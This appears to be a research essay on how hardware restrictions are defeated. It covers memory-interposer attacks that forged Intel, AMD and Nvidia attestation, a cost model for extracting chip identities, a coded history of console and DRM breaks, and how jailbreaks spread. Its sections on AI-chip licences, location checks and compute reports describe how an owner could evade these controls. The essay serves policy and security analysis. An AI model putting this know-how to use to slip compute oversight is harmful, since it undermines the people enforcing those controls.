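Three low-cost physical attacks published in 2025 obtained attestation secrets from servers. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or alter the traffic between them.

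TEEs encrypt data in memory, so someone watching the traffic should learn nothing useful. Early SGX on desktop PCs encrypted data differently at every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a faster method that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. AMD's method does the same. An observer still cannot read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and repetitions during a cryptographic calculation can reveal the key.

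| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under €50 | DDR4 | Intel's provisioning key for SGX; forged AMD reports |
| WireTap | under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel's SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | DDR5 | the Intel key behind SGX and TDX reports; signing keys from a program on an AMD server |

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. In a summary for a conference talk, De Meulemeester (2026) reported reading and writing protected memory on Intel servers, and forging attestation reports on AMD servers with the latest firmware. AMD's firmware already checked for duplicate addresses when a server started, but this interposer creates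 them only afterwards.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, is a passive attack. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers built the interposer from readily available second-hand electronics. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated signal analyser. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

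Researchers recovered an Intel key by watching a single signing operation. Reports from both SGX and TDX, Intel's newer system for protecting whole virtual machines, depend on this kind of key, so the researchers could sign any report for either. The server they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, which is meant to show that a machine has all its security fixes, so even a verifier that required fully updated machines would have accepted the forged reports.

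One of their targets, Secret Network, resembled Wagner's song example. The blockchain, which runs confidential contracts, kept the same master key inside SGX on every computer that validated its transactions. The researchers extracted one computer's private key, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data without forging a report.

### Borrowing an Nvidia chip's report

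TEE.fail affected Nvidia less directly. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators have a TEE called Confidential Computing, which can attest to the chip's identity and state. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) described TEE.fail as defeating the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but the attack did not require breaking into an Nvidia chip.

Instead, they used the leaked Intel key to forge the host computer's report and paired it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. The applications they tested accepted both reports and treated the workload as protected, although it was running without a TEE. The Nvidia report accurately described the chip that signed it, but nothing reliably tied that chip to the machine running the workload.

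A scheme is at risk if it relies on an accelerator's report but leaves other parts of the server to prove where the work happens. An attacker will go after whichever part is easiest to open, and a strong key inside the accelerator does not help if a verifier accepts its signature without checking where it came from.

### "Out of scope"

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel had also indicated that no microcode update could change the memory encryption on current processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

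The position makes sense for the product these companies sell. A bank renting a cloud server wants protection from the cloud company's software and from other customers, and it can reasonably expect the company to guard the building. Even in this setting, KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government might access a server without leaving a trace.

A hardware restriction has the opposite problem, because the person it restricts also controls the building. When the maker calls an attack "out of scope", it is offering no protection against the expected attacker. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain systems that let anyone join with a home computer that produced a valid report.

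### Follow-ups in 2026

A follow-up paper on AMD showed that an owner may not need to open the server. AMD gives each chip its own root secret, which the chip hashes repeatedly to derive a different signing key for each firmware version, with more hashing for older versions. Because hashing cannot be reversed, an attacker who breaks old firmware should be unable to calculate the keys for newer firmware and pretend to be up to date.

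Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root secret from AMD's Milan server processors using software alone. With it they could forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. The attack needs full control of the server's software, which an owner has. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. Shen and Qin found that AMD had fixed the flaw in later generations, but Milan chips start from a boot ROM that AMD cannot change.

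Each Milan chip has a different root secret, so this attack yields one identity at a time. But attacking each chip now mostly involves running software, which makes it much easier to collect many identities.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposed having the verifier check which chip produced each report. Each of the main processor TEEs has a chip identity number, which the verifier can get from the report or from the maker's certificate. An organisation signs a certificate for each machine it keeps in a guarded building, and the verifier accepts only reports whose chip numbers match the organisation's certificate. This rejects a report borrowed from another machine. It also rejects one forged with another machine's stolen key, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds.

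The design assumes that no attacker has physical access to the organisation's own machines. That suits a cloud company protecting its customers, but if the organisation itself wants to evade a restriction, its certificates can't be trusted and somebody else would have to vouch for the machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that Sakurai describes, has independent members confirm where each machine is and vote on additions to a shared register.

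### When one extraction is enough

Extraction from one device affects the whole class when the protected thing can be copied, like a song, a disc key or the parameters of a trained AI model. The same is true when a verifier cannot detect that many devices are using one identity. When the restriction governs work done on the chip itself, extraction affects only that device. A key taken from one speed-limited accelerator does not make any other accelerator faster, unless the chips share a key or a flaw, as described earlier.

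The cost model can express the identity problem. Let x be the cost of extracting one identity, and let L be the number of devices that can use it before somebody notices and revokes it. An attacker who wants N devices to pass the check then pays about

C(N) = F + x·N/L

rounding N/L up to a whole number. Suppose that x is $2,000 (an invented figure), that N is 10,000 and that F is small. If verifiers notice the second use of any identity, L is 1 and the attacker pays $20 million. If each identity can serve 100 devices, the bill is $200,000. If reports are anonymous, as they were in the first SGX, it can be as little as $2,000.

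L depends on record-keeping as well as the chip. If ten verifiers each check for duplicates but never compare their lists, an attacker can use the same identity once with each, so L is 10.

### A licence, a location reply and a report of work

This rule gives different results for three checks proposed for AI accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a usage licence in firmware, under which an accelerator keeps working only if it regularly receives authorisation from its maker or a regulator. As with signed firmware, the chip holds only a public key, so taking one apart does not help an owner produce licences for the others. Breaking one chip therefore affects only that chip, provided that every licence names the chip it is for. If any chip would accept the same licence file, one paying customer could send it to everybody.

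Petrie and Aarne also suggested issuing new licences only to owners who provide evidence that they have used the chips as agreed. An owner who can forge that evidence can get genuine licences without attacking the licensing mechanism.

In a location check, a server with a known position sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 5,000 kilometres away needs at least 50 milliseconds to answer. Borrowing a distant chip's reply, as TEE.fail did with the Nvidia report, therefore fails because the reply takes too long. But an owner with the accelerator's extracted key can defeat the check by leaving the key in a cheap computer near the server and sending the accelerator abroad.

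If the server expects an identified reply from each chip, a computer holding the extracted keys can reply for only one missing accelerator per key, so moving 1,000 accelerators undetected takes 1,000 extractions. If replies were anonymous, one key could be used to reply for all of them.

Signed reports of what a chip computed are the hardest to classify, because the damage from one stolen key depends on what the verifier requires. Suppose that a developer must show that a model came from an approved training run, and that the verifier accepts a record signed by any genuine chip. A forger with one stolen key can then sign a false record for the entire run. The verifier can limit this by checking whether the signing chips could have done the claimed work. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second can do about 8 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a 90-day training run of 10^25 operations should carry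 signatures from at least about 1,300 chips, and a forger would need that many keys.

To find hidden training, the verifier might instead require every registered chip to report how it spent its time. A cheater would then underreport work, which no calculation of capacity can detect. But each stolen key can hide only the work of its own chip, so hiding a run on 10,000 chips requires extracting 10,000 keys.

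The number of extractions also determines whether inspections work. Petrie and Aarne thought a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible damage if opened, was enough for verifying past work because an owner could not open many devices unnoticed. Inspectors who examine 50 of 10,000 chips at random have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one opened chip if the owner has opened 1,000, but only a 0.5% chance if the owner needed to open just one.

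For promises about future use, such as a licence, Petrie and Aarne wanted the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder could reach the keys, because the prospect of inspectors later finding a broken seal would not deter an owner who intends to break the agreement openly.

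## How often has each kind of attack occurred?

There seems to be no published survey of how common each kind of attack is. Making one would require classifying every product on a list of locked products by the same rule, because famous breaks may not be typical.

### Earlier lists

The nearest thing to a count of these attacks is a table that the console hacker Michael Steil showed at a conference in 2007 and updated in 2010 for *Playstation 3 Hacking*. It covers twelve locked devices, plus the iPad from 2010. Each entry lists the device's launch year, its protections, how long it lasted before it was hacked, what the hackers wanted and what else their work made possible. The times range from one day for the iPad to about four years for the PlayStation 3. The hacker group fail0verflow reused the table in its 2010 slides for the Chaos Communication Congress, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers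 destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* compared three consoles in a similar way.

Steil did not record whether owners had to repeat each attack on every device. One reader objected that the table mixed different kinds of defeat. Hackers had broken the first Xbox at the root of its secure boot, where Microsoft could not repair it, while the attacks on the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 exploited errors that an update could fix. Another reader pointed out that Steil had left out a 2006 attack on the Xbox 360's disc drive, which let owners play copied games but not run their own programs. Whether the Xbox 360 was defeated through software or by opening the console therefore depends on which restriction one counts.

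Some sources also list known flaws in trusted execution environments. Enarx's *Vulnerabilities and Attacks* arranges them by technology and date, the blog Unmitigated Risk covers them year by year, and Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) describes the main routes of attack. A product with thirty known flaws has thirty entries in such a list, but a count of restrictions needs one entry per product.

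### The coding rule

The count below is original, and another person applying the same rule would probably code a few rows differently. A case is one restriction on one product. For a console, the restriction is that it runs only software that the maker has approved and the owner has paid for.

Each case gets a code for its first practical public defeat on units sold to customers. "Practical" means that people other than the discoverer could use the attack or, for security products that only researchers attack, that they carried out the whole attack on real hardware. There are four codes:

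- **Class break:** owners could use software or a key, and finding the attack took no known physical work on the hardware.
- **Physical, then class break:** somebody opened, probed or glitched one or a few units, and the first method available to everybody else was a class break.
- **Per-device attack:** somebody had to work on each unit.
- **None known:** nobody has published a practical defeat.

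Opening the case, soldering, or manual work that can damage the device counts as work on the unit. Plugging in a cable, dongle, cartridge or disc does not, even if the owner has to repeat it at every startup. A break that works only on some firmware versions still counts as a class break, because it works on every unit running those versions.

A second column gives the cheapest method available by the time the product went off sale, or by December 2026 if it is still on sale.

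### Consoles and cards not yet described

Hackers ran their own programs on Nintendo's GameCube about a year after its 2001 launch, through an online game that accepted a false update over the network. They used software to bypass the restrictions on Sony's PlayStation Portable (PSP) within about two months of its launch. Sony then spent years issuing firmware updates while hackers looked for ways to reinstall older versions.

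Attacks on Nintendo's Wii went through all the stages. *Console Hacking 2008* (marcan and bushing, 2008) describes how sellers first adapted GameCube drive chips, small boards that fool the disc drive, to the new console. Each owner had to have one fitted. The Wii did not clear most of its memory before entering its mode for GameCube games. The hackers used tweezers to manipulate the memory's wiring on one console and read what was left there, including keys that every Wii shared. They could then study Nintendo's software, and they found an error in how it checked signatures. The first attack that needed no hardware modification was a saved game for "The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess", loaded from a memory card, that gave the hero's horse an overlong name.

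The first practical attack on the handheld Nintendo 3DS was a cartridge for copied games, sold from 2013. Custom firmware followed in 2015. *Keyshuffling Attack for Persistent Early Code Execution in the Nintendo 3DS* (2018) described a way to make custom firmware survive a restart. Nintendo had made the attack possible by adding a layer of encryption in a later model, which weakened start-up code that had seemed secure.

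The first practical attack on the PlayStation 3 was PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that an Australian company announced in August 2010, four months before fail0verflow calculated Sony's signing key. Hobbyists worked out how the dongle operated and soon ported its code to other devices.

On the PlayStation 4, according to Prado, attackers combined a flaw in the web browser with one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sony could fix such flaws with updates. Chen still listed the PlayStation 4 as unbroken in 2019, presumably because nobody had broken its secure boot, but under the rule used here it had been broken by 2018. Similar attacks on the PlayStation 5 began in 2022, and in October 2026 one worked on the newest firmware.

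The most recent console in the count is Nintendo's Switch 2, launched in 2025. On 18 October 2026, Hajhamid (2026) released a software-only attack, described in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, that owners must repeat each time the console starts. The attack took about two weeks of work. Hajhamid first connected a Switch and a Switch 2 to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that it could press buttons, watch the screen and restart the consoles by itself. Codex found a way to divert the browser but did not reach the goal Hajhamid had set, and the jailbreak still took substantial human effort.

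The finished attack started from SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool sold in Nintendo's online shop. Doolan (2026) reported in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that Nintendo appeared to have withdrawn the tool within days and that a later update apparently fixed the flaw. The attack was a class break, but only for consoles that already had the tool and had not been updated.

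Mifare Classic is a contactless card used in building locks and transport tickets. Its security depended partly on keeping the chip's cipher secret. Researchers reverse-engineered the chip, and the cipher was public by 2008. It was weak enough to break with an ordinary card reader. *Tamper Resistance* notes that this compromised locks and ticketing systems in many places, and that similar work on remote car keys led to class breaks that noticeably increased car theft.

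The published attack on the early Switch used only a cable, but researchers had to do physical work first. Before the rest of the system starts, the boot ROM makes its own code unreadable to software. According to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), several researchers independently glitched the chip so that it skipped the instruction that does this, which let them read the code and look for errors.

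### The count

The source in each row of the table is for the first defeat. "Early Switch" and "later Switch" mean consoles sold before and after Nintendo's 2018 factory fix.

| System and launch | First practical defeat | Code | Cheapest method by end of sale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation, 1994 | modchip, by 1995 | per-device | modchip | Prado |
| PlayStation 2, 2000 | modchip, early 2000s | per-device | program on a memory card, most models | Prado |
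| GameCube, 2001 | flaw in an online game, about 2002 | class break | software | *Playstation 3 Hacking* |
| Xbox, 2001 | modchip, 2002 | per-device | saved game | Huang |
| PSP, 2004 | software, 2005 | class break | software | *Playstation 3 Hacking* |
| Xbox 360, 2005 | altered disc drive, 2006 | per-device | glitching board | *Playstation 3 Hacking* |
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | USB dongle, 2010 | class break | custom firmware, older units | *Playstation 3 Hacking* |
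| Wii, 2006 | drive chip, 2006–07 | per-device | software | marcan and bushing |
| 3DS, 2011 | cartridge, 2013 | class break | custom firmware | *Keyshuffling Attack for Persistent Early Code Execution in the Nintendo 3DS* |
| PlayStation 4, 2013 | browser and kernel flaws, by 2018 | class break | software, older firmware | Prado |
| Xbox One, 2013 | none | none known | none | Prado |
| Early Switch, 2017 | boot ROM flaw, 2018 | physical, then class break | cable or dongle | *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* |
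| Later Switch, 2018 | modchip, 2020 | per-device | cartridge for copied games | IPR Center |
| PlayStation 5, 2020 | disc-player flaws, 2022 | class break | software, older firmware | Prado |
| Switch 2, 2025 | software, 2026 | class break | software, older firmware | Hajhamid |
| Pay-TV cards, 1990s | key read from a card, by 1995 | physical, then class break | cloned card | *Tamper Resistance* |
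| CSS (DVD), 1996 | DeCSS program, 1999 | class break | software | *Copyright and DRM* |
| HDCP version 1, 2000 | master key, 2010 | class break | custom hardware with that key | segher and Wanda |
| AACS (Blu-ray), 2006 | leaked key, 2007 | class break | software | *Copyright and DRM* |
| Clipper, 1993 | search for a false field, 1994 | class break | the same search | Blaze |
| Mifare Classic, 1994 | cipher recovered, 2008 | physical, then class break | card reader and software | *Tamper Resistance* |
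| First iPhone, 2007 | software, 2007 | class break | software | *Playstation 3 Hacking* |
| Intel SGX, 2015 | Foreshadow, 2018 | class break | memory interposer | Van Bulck and colleagues |
| AMD SEV-SNP, 2021 | software, 2023 | class break | memory interposer | Unmitigated Risk |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 | Nvidia's test driver, 2021 | class break | mining program | Harmer |

Of the 25 systems, 15 were first defeated by a class break, three by physical work followed by a class break, and six by a per-device attack. Only the Xbox One has no known practical defeat. Class breaks, including those that followed physical work, therefore account for 18 of the 25 systems, or 72%. By the end of sale, a class break was available for 20 systems and only a per-device attack for four.

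All six systems that fell first to a per-device attack are consoles. Eight of the 15 consoles fell first to a class break of either kind, as did all ten of the other systems. Five of the eight consoles launched between 1994 and 2006 fell first to a per-device attack, compared with only one of the seven launched since then.

Much of this is due to disc drives. On the first two PlayStations, the Xbox 360 and the Wii, the first attack made the drive accept a copied disc. A small board or altered drive firmware was enough, because the drive was a separate part that the rest of the console trusted. Makers of later consoles built more of the restriction into software and the main processor, which removed the easy soldering points, but the software also had errors.

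### Coding the doubtful rows the other way

Nearly half of the codes are open to argument. These are the twelve doubtful rows:

| System | Code used | Alternative | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation, PlayStation 2 | per-device | class break | owners could also swap in a copied disc by hand, which cost nothing but risked damage |
| Xbox | per-device | physical, then class break | the key from one console worked on all of them, though using it first took a modchip |
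| Xbox 360 | per-device | class break | if only unapproved programs count, software came first, in 2007 |
| Wii | per-device | physical, then class break | drive chips came first, but left most of the Wii's features locked |
| PlayStation 3 | class break | physical, then class break | Hotz had glitched one console in January 2010, which may have helped the dongle's makers |
| Xbox One | none known | per-device | the 2026 glitch works, but only once in about 10,000 attempts |
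| Early Switch | physical, then class break | class break | the attack itself needed no glitching |
| HDCP | class break | physical, then class break | the group collected keys from about 45 graphics cards |
| Clipper | class break | per-device | a user had to repeat the search for every conversation |
| First iPhone | class break | per-device | Hotz's first unlocking of the phone for other networks required opening it |
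| AMD SEV-SNP | class break | per-device | researchers had glitched AMD's security processor in 2021, two years before the software attack |

Some of these changes favour class breaks and others count against them, so it is worth trying them separately as well as all at once:

| Coding | Class break | Physical, then class break | Per-device | None known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | 15 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
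| All twelve rows changed | 14 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Only changes that favour class breaks | 18 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Only changes that favour per-device attacks | 12 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

As coded, 18 of the 25 systems were first broken by one of the two kinds of class break. Changing the coding of every doubtful case raises that to 20. Depending on which doubtful cases are changed, the count ranges from 15 to 23, so class breaks came first in at least 60% of the systems.

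The claim that most systems fell without any physical work is much weaker. It holds as the systems are coded now, with 15 in that group. But moving the PlayStation 3 and HDCP to the physical group, and Clipper, the iPhone and SEV-SNP to the per-device group, would reduce the number to ten, which is a minority.

### Which kind came first

Four of the six systems that first fell to a per-device attack later had a class break while they were still on sale. The class breaks used a memory-card program on the PlayStation 2, saved games on the Xbox and Wii, and, from December 2023, a cartridge on the later Switch. The cartridge plays copied games without anyone opening the console, but it does not run unapproved programs, so owners who want those still need a modchip.

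Class breaks took longer on the Xbox 360 and the first PlayStation. Hackers found a software attack on the Xbox 360 in 2007, but it worked on only two firmware versions, and Microsoft fixed it quickly. Software that works on every model appeared in March 2025, about nine years after Microsoft stopped making the console. A saved game can now unlock most PlayStations, but that method appeared long after Sony stopped selling them. All six systems eventually had class breaks, but these two came too late to affect sales.

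In four of the 18 systems that fell to a class break first, per-device attacks followed. Sellers developed modchips for the GameCube after the first software attack, and hobbyists have designed them for the PlayStation 3. Intel and AMD fixed the early software flaws in SGX and SEV-SNP, and researchers then attacked the memory bus. The Switch followed the same order, though the table splits it into two rows. Nintendo corrected the flaw at the factory, so owners of later consoles needed a modchip.

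A per-device attack that follows a class break can be quick. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the TEE.fail interposer attack takes three minutes, though it also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The attack is far less work than fitting a modchip.

Physical work on a few units also contributed to class breaks more often than the codes indicate. It helped break the pay-TV cards, Mifare Classic, the early Switch, the Xbox and the Wii, and perhaps the PlayStation 3. This one-time work was not always expensive. A reader of Steil's article who knew the Xbox work recalled that Huang's equipment cost under about $200 and that Huang destroyed one console, out of curiosity.

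### How far the count can be trusted

The 25 systems are not a random sample. Most are famous consumer products, and part of their fame comes from having been broken. A restriction that nobody attacked, or that withstood attacks for ten years without publicity, is unlikely to appear in a history of hacking. The count can show how products that were heavily attacked tended to be broken, but not what share of all restrictions are broken.

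A console's record reflects its owners' motives and effort as well as its design. Steil thought the GameCube had lasted a year with weak protection because many hackers were busy with the Xbox, and that the PlayStation 3 had lasted because Sony let owners install Linux until 2010. The Xbox One may have benefited similarly, since Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode. Several readers disputed Steil's view of hackers' motives, saying that most wanted free games.

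Breaks that their discoverers kept secret are also missing from the record, and it is hard to say which kind of attack this affects more. Neither a workshop that unlocks devices one at a time nor a government with a class break has much reason to publish. Sellers of console hacks had to advertise, so the record is probably more complete for consoles than it would be for equipment that only companies and states buy.

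The rows are also not independent. Sellers reused GameCube drive chips on the Wii, and some of the same people worked on the Wii, HDCP and the PlayStation 3. An error by Nvidia broke the Switch's protection. Because of this overlap, the table holds fewer than 25 independent trials, and a statistical margin of error would overstate its precision.

The table also doesn't show how many owners used each class break. According to the slides for the Chaos Communication Congress, Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis by the end of 2010, and about a million people used the Homebrew Channel, the main program for running unapproved software. That is about 1.4% of consoles sold. About 30 million consoles had a flaw in their start-up code, which Nintendo could correct only in newly made units.

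Only one row, Nvidia's mining limiter, concerns a limit on what a graphics chip may calculate, and it differs from the limits proposed for AI chips. The limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation among many. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a licence that would apply to all work on the chip, and predicts that this would make it simpler to build, with a first version in roughly three months. The miners' trick of running a second calculation beside the restricted one would not work against such a licence. The licence would still depend on firmware and signing keys, which failed in most of the other rows.

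## How fast do class breaks spread?

A maker needs to know how long it has between the first break and the point where ordinary owners are using it. An attack can be public for months before a non-expert can carry it out, and most owners may never try. Spread is easier to follow in five stages:

| Stage | What marks its end | How well the date is usually known |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | somebody has a working attack | poorly |
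| Disclosure | outsiders learn the method or get the key | well |
| Tool | a non-expert can use the attack | fairly well |
| Uptake | owners who want the attack have used it | rarely counted |
| Closure | new or updated units resist the attack | well |

The discovery of a class break is hard to trace because discoverers can stay silent. The people who calculated the HDCP master key didn't explain how they did it until 2024, fourteen years after the key appeared. It is also hard to measure how many people use a break, since owners don't report what they do at home. Usually the only way to count unlocked devices is to run a server that they contact.

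### The AACS key, 2007

HD DVD and Blu-ray, two rival high-definition successors to the DVD, both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Schneier's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) notes that the designers of both formats expected cracks and included ways to restore security for future films. If a player's keys leaked, the AACS group could block them on new discs, and the manufacturer would send customers new keys in an update.

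Each film on an AACS disc had its own key, the title key. A player combined its device keys with data on the disc to get a "processing key", which it used to derive the title key. In December 2006 a hacker called muslix64 published a program that decrypted a film once the user had found that film's key in the memory of a PC playing it. Somebody had to find the key for each film separately. On 11 February 2007 another hacker, arnezami, published a processing key that could be used to decrypt every disc released until then.

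Few people noticed the key for more than two months. According to The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), the AACS group's lawyers began writing to websites in April to demand that they remove it. On Tuesday 1 May, users of the news site Digg learned that it had deleted posts about the key, and they flooded its front page with new ones. Digg gave in at nine that evening. By the next morning, a Google search returned nearly 300,000 pages containing the key. By Friday there were almost 700,000, a figure quoted in Boing Boing's *AACS vows to fight people who publish the key* (2007).

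The group was trying to suppress a key that would soon stop working on new discs. In *AACS Diggs a hole* (Healey, 2007), the group's chairman, Michael Ayers, said it wanted to limit copying in the meantime and to show that it would act against attacks on AACS. The letters probably worked against the first aim by making the key famous three weeks before the new discs came out.

Page counts are weak evidence of how many people copied films. The Tech noted that using the key required technical expertise and special software. Boing Boing joked that more people now knew how to crack HD DVD than owned a player, but most of those people had only seen the 32-character key.

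The new discs went on sale on 22 May, about three months after the first player key leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) explained that the licence gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice before the group blocked their keys. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the old keys failed. But SlySoft, a company in Antigua, had already updated its copying program on 17 May to open the new discs. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the group blocked the others. An anonymous commenter posted the new processing key on 23 May.

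The group could block SlySoft's key too, but only after another 90 days. An attacker with four unused keys could therefore keep new discs decryptable for about a year by releasing each key when the previous one stopped working.

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* argued that the benefit of blocking keys depends on how quickly attackers can extract new ones, and guessed that this would take about three weeks. Attackers can start when the new player software is released, which has to happen before the discs that require it go on sale, so part of those three weeks passes before there are any discs to protect. Healey reported on 2 May, 20 days before the discs went on sale, that both affected makers had already released their new software.

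Blocking a key can backfire. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) gives the example of an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes title keys for only a few films. If the group blocks the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret and publishes them, so anyone can decrypt every older disc. The group may therefore do better to tolerate a leak it knows about, and attackers who understand this can release title keys slowly enough that the group tolerates them. A reader replied that films earn most of their money in the first few weeks, so protecting new releases matters more than protecting old ones.

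In later rounds, attackers opened new sets of keys from April and August 2008 within five days, but nobody published the keys for two sets from that autumn until the following spring.

### evasi0n, 2013

evasi0n was a jailbreak for iPhones, iPads and iPod touches running iOS 6. Four hackers calling themselves the evad3rs released it on Monday 4 February 2013. It combined at least five separate flaws, ran on an ordinary Windows, Mac or Linux computer, and survived restarts. Disclosure and the tool came on the same day, so owners did not have to wait for somebody else to package the attack.

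It also installed Cydia, an app store for jailbroken devices. Uptake is unusually well documented because Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, could count the devices that visited it.

| Time since release | Devices | Share of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.8 million | 0.3% |
| about a day | 1.7 million | 0.6% |
| about four days | 6.9 million | 2.3% |
| one month | more than 14 million | about 5% |
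| six weeks | 18.2 million | 6.1% |

The first-day counts come from MacRumors' *Evasi0n Jailbreak Installed on 1.7 Million Devices Since Monday Release* (2013). The later counts come from MacRumors' *iOS 6.x jailbreak evasi0n hits seven million installs in four days* (2013), BGR's *Popular iOS jailbreaking tool surpasses 14 million downloads in one month* (2013) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple locks down jailbreaking, patches lockscreen bypass bug*. The base is from Apple (2013), which announced a week before evasi0n's release that nearly 300 million devices were running iOS 6.

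The widely reported figure of seven million in four days therefore holds up, but it includes the 1.35 million iPads and 400,000 iPod touches that Freeman had counted alongside 5.15 million iPhones. Apple's total also combines all three products. If iPhones made up between half and three-quarters of that total, evasi0n reached between 2.3% and 3.4% of iPhones on iOS 6 in four days.

Uptake of evasi0n was fastest at the start, at about two million devices a day, and then fell below 300,000 a day. Many early users had waited months because hackers took 136 days to break iOS 6. JailbreakMe 3, a popular jailbreak from 2011, drew 1.4 million downloads in its first nine days. Freeman attributed evasi0n's faster start to the long wait, though Apple had also sold many more devices by 2013.

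Apple patched the evasi0n jailbreak after 43 days, by which time people had used it 18 million times, according to *Apple Releases Patch For Evasi0n Jailbreak (After It's Used 18 Million Times)* (l33tdawg, 2013). The update, iOS 6.1.3, protected the devices that installed it. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 6.1.3* credits the evad3rs with finding four of the flaws that the update fixed.

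### From disclosure to a tool

The wait for a tool was short in other well-known class breaks too, compared with the time before anybody disclosed an attack:

| Break | From launch to disclosure | From disclosure to packaged tool |
|---|---|---|
| DeCSS (DVD) | about 3 years | none |
| PlayStation 3 signing key | about 4 years | about 2 weeks |
| Nintendo Switch boot ROM | about 1 year | about 2 months, for a commercial kit |
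| checkm8 (iPhone) | 2 to 8 years, depending on the model | about 6 weeks |
| Nvidia's mining limiter, full unlock | about 15 months | none |

The DVD and Nvidia breaks had no gap because the first thing the public saw was a working program. In the other three, the discoverers published a method or a flaw, and other people turned it into something owners could use. The five breaks are famous partly because somebody made them usable, so the table probably understates the typical wait by leaving out flaws that nobody developed further.

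Hobbyists have often raced to provide such tools without being paid. *Copyright and DRM* describes how people in the 1980s competed to remove copy protection from new PC software and put it online as soon as possible after launch.

### Downloads and soldering

There seems to be no published count of installed modchips, but sales give a rough limit. The IPR Center put Team Xecuter's modchip revenue at tens of millions of dollars. If the group took in $50 million at $50 per product, it sold a million products over several years. Owners installed evasi0n on more devices than that in about a day.

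Many people can copy a file at once, but a technician has to install each modchip at a bench. The only delay for evasi0n was at Freeman's servers, which went offline several times under the traffic, and more servers would have fixed that. If a technician could install eight modchips a day, unlocking 18.2 million devices in 43 days would take about 53,000 technicians.

When an attack requires a technician to work on each device by hand, the time this takes protects products sold in the millions much better than rare ones, because a few dozen technicians could break every unit of a rare product within weeks.

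### Why most owners never use a break

The evasi0n jailbreak was free and easy to run, but six weeks after its release, people had used it on only about 6% of iOS 6 devices. About 1.4% of Wii owners used the Homebrew Channel. Many owners have no use for what the restriction blocks, or don't know that a break exists.

Some owners would lose something by using a class break. iPhone owners who wanted to keep the evasi0n jailbreak had to refuse iOS 6.1.3, the update that blocked it. That update also fixed a flaw that let anyone holding the phone get past its lock screen. The iPhone hacker MuscleNerd, quoted in Intego's *Apple iOS 6.1.3 Update Fixes Passcode Bug* (2013), warned that most models could not return to the earlier version after updating. Intego thought many people would keep the jailbreak and live with the flaw.

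Console makers can also ban modified consoles from their online services, as Microsoft did with the Xbox 360 in 2009. An owner who mostly plays with friends may then lose the main reason for having the console.

Updates and lawsuits have deterred businesses from using unlicensed software more than locks have. Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that running unlicensed software became "crazy" once Microsoft began monthly security updates in 2003. Large firms were already wary because software companies had sued a few of them.

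A trivial software lock can work if users don't suspect it is one. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control software displayed a fault code every few months and told the user to call technical support. The code was a disguised licence number, and customers who had paid got a password that kept the program running. A customer who understood the trick could easily have defeated it, but usually a junior clerk saw the message and phoned the office.

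In the cost model, lost updates, bans and inconvenience add to u, the unit cost of a class break. A maker can therefore raise u without fixing the flaw if owners need something only the maker can supply. But restrictions can push paying customers towards a break. Anderson recalled that people with legitimate licences often used unprotected copies of programs because they were easier to back up and often more reliable.

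The reward for breaking a restriction can also disappear before a tool is released. When the full unlock for Nvidia's cards came out, Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti would need nearly a year of mining to pay for itself, and Ethereum was due to stop using miners within months. Existing owners could still gain from the unlock, but buying new cards to use it made little sense.

### Has AI shortened the search for flaws?

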